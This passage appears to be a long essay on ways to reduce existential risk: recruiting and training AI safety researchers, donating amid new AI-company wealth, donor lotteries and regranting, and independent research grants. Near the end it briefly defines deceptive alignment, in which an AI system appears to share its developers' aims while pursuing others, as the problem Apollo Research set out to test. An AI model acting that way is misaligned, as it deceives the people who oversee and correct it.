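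Getting someone to start earlier adds less than recruiting someone who would never have joined, but it can still change the result. In the pessimistic case above, 5.7 of the 6 recruits would have joined anyway. If the programme brought each of them in half a year sooner, at 0.3 of the organiser's productivity, it would add about 0.86 person-years and raise the total from 0.45 to 1.3, just enough to justify the organiser's year.

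### Evidence with a comparison group

A programme can estimate what its participants would have done otherwise by comparing them with people who wanted the same help and did not get it. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that advises people who want to work for animals, did this in 2020 and 2021 with two randomised trials, one of a careers call of about an hour and one of an online course of about nine weeks. It offered the help to half of the applicants and turned down the rest. The charity works on a different cause, but recruiters for work on existential risk use very similar calls and courses.

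Six months after applying, about 10 more people per 100 in the call group than in the control group said they had found a new role in which they could help animals. The course seemed to affect plans more than actions. The difference was equivalent to about 10 more people per 100 substantially changing their long-term career plans. Neither service had a clear effect on attitudes.

In the invented programme, the training led 2 of 30 participants (about 7 in 100) to take up the work in the hopeful case, and 1 in 100 in the gloomy case. The charity's figure of one in ten would be better than either, but it is uncertain. The charity invited only 68 people to a call, so one in ten is about seven people, and a role that someone describes as useful may not be the kind of work the organiser had in mind.

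A larger share of the control group also failed to answer the second survey, so the people who remained in the two groups may no longer have been alike. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. The charity also checked applicants' jobs on LinkedIn, which did not require survey answers. It found the results promising, but the ratings were subjective and covered at most 13 months. Calls and courses like these probably change some careers, but the trials were too small and lost too many participants to estimate the number.

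Larger trials are possible. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, randomly assigned places in summer science programmes for American high-school students. The programmes raised the share of students who later graduated from college by 2 to 8 percentage points, according to J-PAL's *Investing in students early*, an interview with the researchers. Staff had objected that a lottery might turn away the best applicants, so the researchers ranked the applicants, guaranteed the strongest a place in one of three programmes, and drew the control group only from the rest. An AI safety fellowship with far more good applicants than places could use the same design, and would learn most about the borderline applicants it finds hardest to choose between.

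### What one organiser can run

MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, began as a part-time project by students at Stanford. Ryan Kidd took part in the pilot while finishing a physics doctorate in Australia, where he also helped to run a university group. During the research phase, he sent an organiser a document on how he would improve the programme. They asked him to join the team, and he has co-led MATS since late 2022. MATS is now among the largest recipients of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building funding. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, says his organisation would not exist without MATS.

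In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, describes Redwood and the training programme MATS as two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done, and says that MATS looks "at the very least competitive". His opinion carries some weight because he has no obvious reason to favour a different approach from his own organisation's. But MATS is famous because it succeeded, while student projects that folded after a term have no alumni to praise them. 80,000 Hours warns that university groups easily fall apart without strong organisers.

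Most volunteers will run something much smaller. When Wu arrived at Harvard, the group he later directed was an informal gathering of seven to ten people who met each week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. Adam Kaufman, another Harvard student, thinks he owes his job at Redwood to a conversation with Shlegeris at a student retreat. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with a talk, a meetup or a dinner party, or teaching on a course someone else designed. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, would like researchers to do more of this themselves.

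A reading group is probably a safer choice than a blog. In the Coefficient Giving team's experience, events and programmes can do a fair amount of good without being exceptional, while a few books, blogs and videos reach enormous audiences and most reach hardly anyone. Advice calls also take little time once someone has set them up. Animal Advocacy Careers needed about two hours for each additional call, including preparation and follow-up. If one call in ten led to a new role, each role would take about 20 hours of work. Counting the charity's full 15 weeks of work, the same estimate gives about 90 hours per role, which is a fairer figure for somebody starting from nothing.

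### The meta trap

If recruiting achieves more than direct work, new recruits should presumably recruit too. In *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, Wildeford (2015, publishing as Peter Hurford) worried about where this leads. He imagined paying someone to find volunteer mentors, who advise student groups, which recruit students, who later get jobs and give money to good charities. He had funded something similar. Each extra link may add leverage, but it also adds another way to fail. If each of five links has a 0.8 chance of holding, the whole chain holds only about a third of the time.

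Things get worse if the students learn that starting student groups is the best thing anyone can do. The groups then produce more groups and nothing else. Wildeford compared this to a joke from his college days about a "Club Club" whose meetings would be entirely about finding members for Club Club. He also thought that supporting recruitment in general lets people avoid deciding which problem matters most, and that they have to stop preparing at some point and begin the actual work. (Toby Ord has argued that growth is worth most early on, which makes that point a matter of timing.)

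He also objects that the multiplier argument counts a year of direct work as only one person-year, even though excellent work attracts people too. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, spent little effort on marketing in its early years and grew largely because people admired its research. An academic who does research may also train dozens of students. One person-year is therefore too low an estimate for someone who would do outstanding research.

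Todd (2015), in *Why we need more meta*, replied that everyone already accepted these warnings and that the question was how much meta-work there should be. Todd, who worked at 80,000 Hours, estimated that effective altruism spent less than 5 per cent of its resources on meta-work, and a commenter who added up the budgets also arrived at about 5 per cent. Todd guessed that 10 to 20 per cent would be about right. Wildeford was dividing his own donations equally between meta-work and direct work and hoped to set an example. If the whole movement had followed it, there would have been ten times as much meta-work, so both men favoured an increase. But these figures describe a movement that gave most of its money to global poverty charities, and they are no guide to AI safety in a year with 2,000 research fellows.

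Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, was less worried about Club Club. He ran a local group himself, and thought every such chain eventually leads to some direct work. An organisation that helps many groups is also unlikely to achieve nothing, since at least some of them will succeed. He worried more that people would overestimate how much they achieve. Overestimates compound along a chain. If five organisations in a row each overstate their effect by 20 per cent, the one at the top overstates its final effect by a factor of about 2.5. Targets can also be misleading. A student group that wants to maximise pledges to give to charity might offer free food and apply social pressure, and end up with pledges from students who soon drop out.

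Shah was most concerned about the gap between average and marginal impact. Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, claimed to raise an average of $104 for every dollar it spent across all its activities, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. An extra dollar usually goes to the least effective activity, and Shah would not have been surprised if, on the pessimistic assumptions, that dollar had raised less than a dollar. Todd answered that small organisations often become more efficient as they grow, which Shah conceded, and asked for a detailed case that the traps were real problems rather than possible ones. The request was fair, but recruiters hold most of the data needed to make that case. Shah still wanted meta-charities to have more money.

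In *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (2012), Muehlhauser warned that recruiters can get stuck in meta-work, based on what he had seen around the Singularity Institute. He suggested they also give a small sum, such as $15 a month, to strategy work or direct work. The money itself hardly matters, and the point is presumably to keep up the habit of asking which work deserves it.

More recent experience only partly supports him. 80,000 Hours agrees that people move from direct work to capacity building more easily than the other way round, because organising a fellowship impresses few employers outside the field. But Kairos, which trains the organisers of university groups, finds that most of them go on to look for research jobs, as Wu did. Students seem to leave capacity building readily, perhaps too readily for the good of their groups, so the warning applies more to people who make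 a career of it than to volunteers.

### Has capacity building done more harm than good?

The calculation assumes that the recruits' work reduces the risk. If their work increases it, the same multiplier applies to the harm. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving post argued that three leading AI companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were in a loose sense products of capacity building to reduce existential risk. The commenter wrote that anyone who counts them should probably conclude that capacity building has been strongly harmful so far, though it was "not clear" that one should count them. A New York Times article on how the three companies began makes their link to capacity building plausible. According to the short summary in Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, many of their backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it.

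Habryka, another commenter, found it plausible that the total is negative but objected to counting the costs broadly and the benefits narrowly. Habryka argued that if the companies count, so should the existence of a community that has worried publicly about AI for many years and that people now ask for advice. The grantmaker agreed, and doubted that the companies had sped up AI by much. On this view, the world without the movement would have reached dangerous AI only slightly later and understood it much less.

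This dispute is about replaceability, applied to harm rather than benefit. The recruiters are responsible for one year's acceleration if other people would have built similar companies a year later, and for far more if nobody would have done so for a decade. Neither side estimated this delay, so the argument over the past remains unresolved.

The effect of the next recruit is easier to judge. AI companies now attract so much money and talent from elsewhere that one more employee does little to speed them up. Figures on MATS alumni also give some idea of how many go on to work on making AI more capable. One commenter cited an analysis in which 49 per cent of alumni were working or interning on alignment or control, 29 per cent were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4 per cent were working on capabilities. Another commenter, who wrote of "our alumni", gave a less favourable ratio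 from later career data, with eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities.

Even at eight to one, the programme does net harm only if the typical capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as the typical safety researcher does good. The second commenter thought one new safety researcher would offset perhaps 100 new capabilities researchers, or at least 10. These ratios are for typical researchers, but the original complaint was about founders. A single alumnus who starts a leading AI company could outweigh hundreds of ordinary careers, yet would count as only one person in a survey of alumni.

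People also disagree about which jobs count as reducing risk. Some critics think that making current systems more reliable speeds up AI without solving the problems that more powerful systems will pose. Habryka thinks some capacity building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, depending on where it puts people. He distrusts programmes that funnel people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. He favours those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. An organiser who agrees with him might have to count a safety job at a leading AI company as a failure, though MATS would presumably count it as a success.

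## When is money the more useful contribution?

A donor who changes her mind can give to something else next month. This flexibility is a large part of the case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. It matters because knowledge about existential risk changes quickly, and other contributions are harder to redirect. A researcher who has spent ten years on one problem gives up a lot by moving to another, and an organiser who comes to think that her recruits took the wrong jobs cannot reassign them. Earning to give also requires no special talent for the direct work. Someone who would make a mediocre AI researcher may be an excellent accountant, and her donations can pay someone better suited to research.

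In a June 2026 forum post, *Career Choice*, themasterchief166 asked for advice on a fairly typical version of the decision. The poster, an engineering graduate, could become a researcher in a neglected field such as energy storage, or earn perhaps $400,000 a year as a machine-learning engineer and give $100,000 of it to researchers in areas such as biosecurity and AI policy. This is a strong case for giving money, because working in those areas did not appeal to the poster and donating is the obvious other way to contribute to them. One commenter doubted the salary, because competition for these jobs is fierce, and thought that effective altruism was much shorter of talent than of money.

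### The money available in 2026

In 2017 donors gave about $9 million to AI safety. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and supplied the 2025 figure. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropic funding for AI safety totaled less than $5 billion through mid-2026. Coefficient also funds work on global health and farm animals. It directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to its chief executive's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). By September it was on track to direct $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), so AI safety would receive about half.

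Far more money may follow. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out where charitable money could come from. The estimates use share prices ranging from $83 to $95.

| Source | Estimated value | What stands between it and a charity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company has announced no timetable for giving it away |
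| Shares pledged by staff | $23 billion | Many staff cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion | It comes in shares, so its value moves with the price |
| Pledges by the seven co-founders | $112 billion | The pledges are revocable, and some shares may stay locked up until November 2027 |

None of this money is earmarked for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses of the fund. Its main example is help for workers harmed by AI's effects on the labour market. The staff will choose for themselves.

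Nan Ransohoff of the payments firm Stripe estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean giving away $37 billion annually, and her upper figure is $100 billion. As TNW pointed out, Berger's figure of about $40 billion restates her model, and Coefficient is the largest expected beneficiary, so his figure is not independent support for hers. In the Spear's article *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, published before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the consultant Ben Morton Wright said he was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed". Anthropic has since provided more evidence by moving 5 per cent of its shares into the fund, but it still owns the fund.

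Work on nuclear and biological risk has had less dependable funding. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Pandemic work lost a backer the following year when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Donors still give about $1 billion a year to biosecurity, but 80,000 Hours says only a small fraction goes to preventing pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe. A donor who cares about these risks therefore has to ask both whether a project is good and who will fund it in three years.

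### What a flood of money does to a small gift

Extra money usually achieves less as the total grows, because funders pick the best projects first. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of annual funding adds the same amount of good. On this assumption, annual funding of F does k × ln F of good for some constant k, and one more dollar adds k/F. If funding grows fivefold, an extra dollar does a fifth as much good, so a $5,000 gift achieves what $1,000 would have achieved before.

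The value of a dollar has probably fallen by less than the formula suggests. Taken literally, the formula also implies that a dollar did more than a hundred times as much good in 2017 as in 2026, which is hard to believe because the few dozen people in the field in 2017 could not have used much more money. The field now has far more people and projects to fund, so k has presumably grown along with F.

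The same reasoning can change which risk a small donor should choose. By Toby Ord's estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. If the two risks are equally easy to reduce and returns are logarithmic, a dollar does more good in nuclear work only when that work has less than a hundredth of AI safety's funding. That threshold is $10 million a year if AI safety receives $1 billion, and $50 million if it receives $5 billion. More funding for AI safety could therefore make nuclear work the better choice even if neither risk changed.

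How much money will reach AI safety is very uncertain. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models a scenario in which annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. The field can use only $0.92 billion of that well in 2028, and can't absorb the full annual amount until 2033. The starting figures look low. The model has the whole field receiving $0.22 billion in 2025, about half of what 80,000 Hours reports for Coefficient alone, and Coefficient plans to spend $1 billion in 2026, more than the model estimates the field could use two years later. A narrower definition of AI safety may explain some of the gap. If the starting point were Coefficient's $1 billion, funding would rise about sevenfold rather than seventeenfold.

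The model is more useful for distinguishing money that donors have set aside from money that someone has spent well. If a fund already holds more than it can place, another $5,000 may sit unused for years. But if a donor finds a good project that the fund would have missed, the value of her gift depends on how much the field is actually spending. In the model, that spending rises to 4.2 times the 2025 level, so with logarithmic returns her dollar would still be worth about a quarter of a 2025 dollar.

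### Giving before the new money arrives

If funding is about to rise fivefold, a dollar spent now does five times as much as one spent afterwards. A donor who waited would have to earn a 400 per cent return in the meantime to do as well. Early money also helps organisations hire and grow so that they can use the later money. Coefficient Giving expected much more money for global health work in future, and for both these reasons it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's global health charities from $175 million to $1 billion.

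The staff donations may take some time to reach charities. Many will probably pass through donor-advised funds, accounts from which the holder can recommend grants at any time, with no annual minimum. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, who matches donors with scientific projects and warns that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, though he thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

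But large funders also expect the new money. Coefficient has already more than doubled its AI safety spending, which uses up some of the opportunities for early donors. If a project could start just as well in 2028, the new money will pay for it then, so a gift today only makes it start sooner. Early donations help most when an opportunity won't last, such as when a researcher has to answer a job offer this month.

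The expected new funding might also fail to arrive. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person who commented on a draft shared an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the field's existing funders also have much of their wealth in AI, in which case a crash would reduce both existing and new funding.

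A small chance of a crash matters more than one might expect. Suppose that there is a 90 per cent chance that funding rises fivefold and a 10 per cent chance that it falls to a fifth of today's level. With logarithmic returns, a dollar saved for later is worth 0.2 in the first case and 5 in the second, compared with 1 for a dollar spent today. Its expected value is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68.

Giving now is still better, but by a factor of about one and a half instead of five, and if the chance of a crash is one in six, giving now and giving later are equally good. The calculation assumes that her savings survive the crash and that AI safety work matters as much afterwards. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that funding may be worth much less if AI has stalled, which would favour giving now. The calculation also implies that a dentist is better placed to give later than a machine-learning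 engineer, who might lose her job in the same crash.

### Where a small donor has an edge

Large funders are slow. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, says that evaluations at Coefficient regularly take months. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker there, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly. A private donor can't fund a whole organisation but can decide over a weekend, and $5,000 may cover someone's rent while a large funder decides.

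She may also know people no funder has heard of. A former colleague or teacher has watched the applicant work, whereas a grantmaker with several hundred proposals has to rely on credentials and references. One commenter on Kim's post trusted neither, and would rather make many small grants than a few large ones to people with impressive records. He also favoured paying people after they have done good work, since finished work is easier to judge than potential. This would suit a cautious donor, but it would not help an applicant who needs the money to start.

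A small donor faces adverse selection, meaning that the proposals still looking for money are disproportionately the bad ones. She often sees a proposal after several funders have turned it down, and they may have known something she doesn't. She can at least ask the applicant which funders refused and why. If they refused because the sum was too small or the subject was politically awkward, she may have found a real funding gap.

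Small donors have less to lose by funding subjects that are awkward for nearly every large funder. Anthropic, for example, will not use the shares in its fund for lobbying or political giving, though it gives to a political group separately. People whose wealth consists of AI shares may also hesitate to support a campaign to slow the industry down.

### Giving somebody else the decision

Regranting is meant to give larger sums the same advantages. A funder gives chosen individuals a budget, and they make grants on their own judgement. Manifund, which runs a website where people raise money for projects, has given AI safety experts regranting budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* covers some of the results.

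The best example is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Four regrantors gave its founders a total of $143,200 in late 2023, before anyone else had funded their research. One, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the lead researcher at MATS, so he knew things about him that an outside donor could not have known. The group later received $500,000 from the larger Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thinks it would probably have received such money even without the early grants, in which case they let it start several months sooner and gave it some financial security. The lead researcher believes the early grants also helped persuade later funders, because the regrantors' names were public.

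ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, had been running on $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it $37,000. According to one of them, philanthropists were afraid to fund work on China, partly for political reasons and partly because they lacked expertise. ChinaTalk's audience has since grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers. This suggests that the regrantors picked a good publication, but a larger readership doesn't by itself lower existential risk.

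Gavin Leech's survey of current AI safety research had more mixed results. Two regrantors quickly gave $9,000, enough for the cheapest version. Coefficient noticed the proposal through a Manifund post and added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. The survey came out but attracted about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous year's edition. A planned version for policymakers never appeared, and the spare money went towards the next edition. One of the two regrantors is less sure than Richardson that it was a particularly good grant.

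Richardson looks for early projects that need money fast, opportunities that Coefficient might miss, and grants that draw on what the regrantor personally knows. By these criteria, an excellent project can still be a poor fit for a regrant. If a large funder was about to support it, the regrant mostly saves that funder money.

Richardson works for Manifund and wrote the review while the organisation was seeking donors for its next round. He describes his judgements as "low-confidence hot takes". The successes show that regranting can find good projects early, but they are weak evidence about the average regrant, which is what a donor to the scheme would be paying for.

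### A donor lottery

Choosing well takes about as much research for a gift of $5,000 as for one of $100,000, so small donors have little reason to do it. A donor lottery gets round this. Twenty people each put $5,000 into a pool of $100,000, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. Each has a 5 per cent chance of winning, so the sum that each can expect to direct is

0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000,

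exactly what she put in. But if choosing well takes 100 hours, only the winner has to spend them. Without the lottery, the twenty donors would need 2,000 hours between them.

Suppose 100 hours of research would make every dollar do 50 per cent more good. On a $5,000 gift, the improvement is worth $2,500, or $25 an hour, and many people would reasonably skip the research. On $100,000, it is worth $50,000, or $500 an hour. A donor can instead put $5,000 into a lottery for a 5 per cent chance to direct $100,000. If the winner does the research, each entry is worth 0.05 × $150,000 = $7,500 in expectation, compared with $5,000 for a gift made without research. The winner also has more options than she had with $5,000, because $100,000 can pay someone for a year.

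In a donor lottery, a donor's 5 per cent chance of directing everyone else's money makes up for the risk that somebody with foolish priorities will win and waste her $5,000. That person would have wasted his own $5,000 in any case. A better reason to stay out is that the winner may not know what she already knows about where money is needed. Someone whose former student needs $5,000 by Friday should give it to the student. The lottery also has no benefit if the winner would not research where to give, and everybody has to trust whoever holds the pool.

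### Who will give the money away?

Like Coefficient, other major funders have told 80,000 Hours that the number of grantmakers on their staff limits how much they give. Even if annual funding for AI safety only doubled from its 2026 level, the field would need dozens more grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient, says a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent for another year.

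The grantmaker gets the $30 million spent a year sooner but does not add it to the field, so her contribution is less than three hundred times a donation of $100,000. If the delay would have reduced the money's value by a tenth, she saves the equivalent of $3 million. If there was also a 90 per cent chance that Coefficient would have hired somebody equally good, her counterfactual contribution is $300,000 in that year. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the comparison depends on replaceability. With the other assumptions unchanged, the donation would be worth more only if the chance of an equally good replacement was above about 97 per cent. The shortage suggests that the chance is lower, though Muehlhauser is describing posts that he wants people to apply for.

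Most people who can earn a high salary could not get such a post. Funders want applicants who already know the field and judge people well, and even junior jobs are hard to get. A post at Coefficient Giving would also put the grantmaker inside an institution. Kim suggests dividing the work so that outsiders can do part of it. An applicant now has to work out what the field needs, design a project and show that she is the right person to run it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, accepts ideas from people who do not intend to carry them out. It pays $10,000 for a published proposal or $1,000 for a shorter idea, then helps to find funders and someone to lead the project. Coefficient has also started to advertise for founders through *Project Tailwind*, a call for new AI safety initiatives. This fits the view that it is short of people to fund as well as people to choose them.

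Whether donating $100,000 a year is more useful than taking a research post depends on whether money or good researchers are scarcer. If good researchers are waiting for money, someone who takes a funded post displaces one of them, while her donation would add one. If good posts stand empty, there may be nobody worth hiring with the donation. Suppose her own research is worth 1 unit a year, but there is an even chance that someone equally good would have taken the post, so she adds 0.5. Suppose also that her donation would pay a researcher who produces 0.6. If there is a 70 per cent chance that another donor would have paid him, her donation adds 0.18, which is less than she would add by taking the post. If the chance is only 10 per cent, her donation adds 0.54, which is slightly more.

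New money from AI companies makes the first figure more likely for researchers whom large funders already know. The second may be closer for an unknown researcher whom the donor found herself. The engineer in the forum post would add nothing to biosecurity or AI policy by researching energy storage, so even a gift that somebody else would probably have made does more for those fields. Whether the gift does more good overall depends on how valuable the energy storage research would have been.

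## Can an independent researcher do useful work?

An independent researcher has to find her own income, research question, critics and readers, which an employer would otherwise supply. Some live on savings. Others apply for a personal grant, and for years an obvious place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund, which grew out of the effective altruism movement and came to accept applications from anyone at any time. One of its guest managers said the fund's managers were often keen to pay people for about six months to try alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The usual rate was 70 per cent of what the person could earn in industry, though someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get a smaller share and someone who could earn $50,000 might get the full amount.

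The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019 grant decision* included $20,000 for Connor Flexman to do independent research with John Salvatier. Its *December 2021 grant recommendations* included $50,000 for John Wentworth's alignment research, a grant the fund referred to a private donor. A collaborator is valuable because nobody else has to read an independent researcher's drafts. Researchers without one look for critics on forums, in shared offices and among the people whose work they build on, then publish, often as a forum post. Somebody who can affect the risk still has to use the result, and the policy memo was weakest at this step.

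### Questions that no employer pays for

Working alone makes most sense when a question is useful but no employer has asked it. The engineer David Denkenberger wanted to know how people could survive if smoke from a nuclear war or ash from a huge volcanic eruption blocked the sun for years and crops failed. In 2014 he and Joshua Pearce published a book about foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood and bacteria fed on natural gas. The work was only partly independent, since Pearce was a professor at an American university. Denkenberger later held university posts too, and in 2017 he helped found ALLFED, a charity that continues the research. Independence seems to have mattered mostly at the start, when someone had to decide the question was worth studying.

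Independent research may also suit a young field, where even experts disagree about what the problem is and newcomers have less to catch up on. People who make this argument often cite Einstein, who did his famous work of 1905 while employed at a patent office, but his example is a poor guide to how the average grant will turn out.

Grants can also test people who seem too risky for any organisation to hire. Firing someone hurts morale, and probation takes up a manager's time, so employers tend to avoid applicants who might turn out either excellent or useless. As one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund pointed out, a few months of independent work give such a person something to show. The test is fairly cheap. The fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average, according to EA Funds, which ran it.

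The other advantage is independence from AI companies. If the only paid work in AI safety is at an AI company, people may take it even when something else would do more good, and the company's money and prestige could make it harder for them to judge the risks it creates. A researcher on a grant can publish a result that embarrasses the company. But she still has to please a funder, and much of the expected new funding would come from people who own shares in AI companies.

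### Working without a supervisor

The same manager nonetheless thought it was hard to do great work alone, and wanted applicants for long grants to explain why no organisation would be a good home for them. (Some colleagues were more worried about bad incentives inside institutions, especially universities, and so were readier to pay for independent research.)

The main difficulty is a lack of feedback. One independent researcher in London, who had nearly been hired by research organisations there, struggled to decide whether to persist with an idea or try another, because each attempt took so long and nobody experienced was commenting on the work. Another thought that a group would have made him far more effective, if only because colleagues could share the routine programming and spot his mistakes. These are anecdotes, but the reasoning is sound. Someone working alone can spend a whole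 six-month grant on a bad experimental design that a supervisor might have noticed in the second week.

Failing as an independent researcher can also hurt a person's career. Two years of independent research without a good paper may look worse to an employer than an ordinary job, whereas a student who finishes a mediocre doctorate still has the degree.

Grant income depends on funders whose circumstances change. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, the departing chair reports that after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund received more applications while the field had less money. The fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and some replies took much longer. Its *April 2023 grant recommendations* mention a temporary measure that affected roughly the bottom 40 per cent of grants above its funding bar, because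 the fund was unsure how much money it would have.

The fund closed in 2026. Its last head, Caleb Parikh, writes in *Closing the LTFF* that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do. Grants to individuals, among others, had also created legal difficulties for the charity behind the fund, and he had begun to adjust which grants he would consider to suit what the charity could handle. Individuals can now apply to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million, or to Lightcone Commons, which expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. But the Transformative AI Fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI, so a researcher who wants to follow Denkenberger's example has lost a possible funder.

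An independent researcher can rent computing power and download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Even with enough money, though, she cannot examine the unfinished versions of a company's proprietary model, where dangerous behavior may first appear.

One person who weighed these problems took a job on the events team of the Centre for Effective Altruism instead of doing independent AI research, and wrote about the decision roughly a year later. The job brought regular criticism from capable colleagues, private healthcare during a long recovery from concussion, and a manager who helped when a project became overwhelming. The writer also learned a surprising amount about AI safety, partly by helping to run a summit and partly because people trusted an employee with unpublished documents. The writer concluded that changing the world usually takes a group, and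 that independent projects are useful mainly once the person is no longer independent.

The writer was only about 60 per cent sure of having chosen well. The alternative to independent research was organising events, not doing research at an institution, so the account is better evidence that organisations help their staff learn than that they produce more useful research. The writer's early projects had helped to win the job, which suggests that it may make sense to do independent work for a while and then leave it. A reader who had made a similar move worried about the opposite mistake, growing too comfortable to leave.

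### What became of the grants

The Long-Term Future Fund approved 34 of 211 applications in 2020, for a total of about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it approved 263 of 878, for about $9.1 million. The approval rate rose from 16 to 30 per cent, while the average grant fell slightly, from about $38,000 to about $35,000. The approval counts include people who made videos, ran events or retrained, so they are upper limits on the number of independent researchers funded.

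Far less is known about results. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up the outcomes of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them, mostly by quickly searching the web and two forums.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
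| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 met or beat expectations, and six lacked enough information to judge. The success rate would be 48 per cent if all six had failed and 74 per cent if they had all gone well. This uncertainty matters because those six grants were the largest on average. Sempere followed up with some of the quiet grantees and learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, which makes even good work less likely to reduce a risk.

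Sempere rated each project against what he expected of it, not by its effect on existential risk. He published only two of the ratings in detail, and neither was for research. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000, and his average audience grew from about 20,000 views to 107,000. Sempere rated this project as better than expected, but he could not tell how many viewers had become researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000 and stayed open, which he rated as about what he expected. He had to leave out five grants because of conflicts of interest, and he has received money from the fund himself.

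His most useful finding for applicants is that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Applicants might therefore do a small, unpaid version of their project before asking for money. This is sensible advice for people with savings or free evenings, but people with neither can't follow it.

More encouragingly, someone who spent less than 20 minutes looking up about 18 recipients of the fund's early-career grants found at least 14 doing work clearly relevant to AI safety or related causes. However, the recipients might have found such work without the grants, and a relevant job later doesn't show that the research they did on the grant was good.

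The departing chair's own list of "great" grants supports the same conclusion. It includes a prediction market, a podcast, a forecasting tournament, Miles's videos and the MATS training programme. Vanessa Kosoy, who received $100,000 to develop a mathematical theory of AI alignment, is one of only two individual researchers on the list. The fund's best-known successes were mostly things other people could watch, use or join.

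### From a grant to Apollo Research

Supporters of personal grants would probably choose Marius Hobbhahn's career as their example. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book about advanced AI. He took degrees in cognitive science and computing, then began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022, a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid him to do safety research on the side.

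In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Hobbhahn says the grant removed his excuses. It eased his worries about whether the work was financially responsible and what it would do to his career, and he was encouraged that somebody thought he was good enough to bet on. He paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. There he decided that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, was the biggest problem, and that nobody was building tests for it. MATS gave him time to run experiments and find his first colleagues. His mentor, Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to start an organisation, and donors provided the initial capital for Apollo Research.

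The grant mattered, but it supported him for about a year at most, and he already had years of training. The idea for Apollo came out of a programme with mentors and peers, whom independent researchers usually lack. His path fits the pattern in which a short period of independent work leads to an institution.

His account is also weak evidence of how the next applicant will fare, because the grantmaker who collected it chose people whose work she already thought important. She also appears to be the former chair of the fund that paid him. Nobody collected accounts from people who spent six months on an idea that failed and then went back to software engineering.

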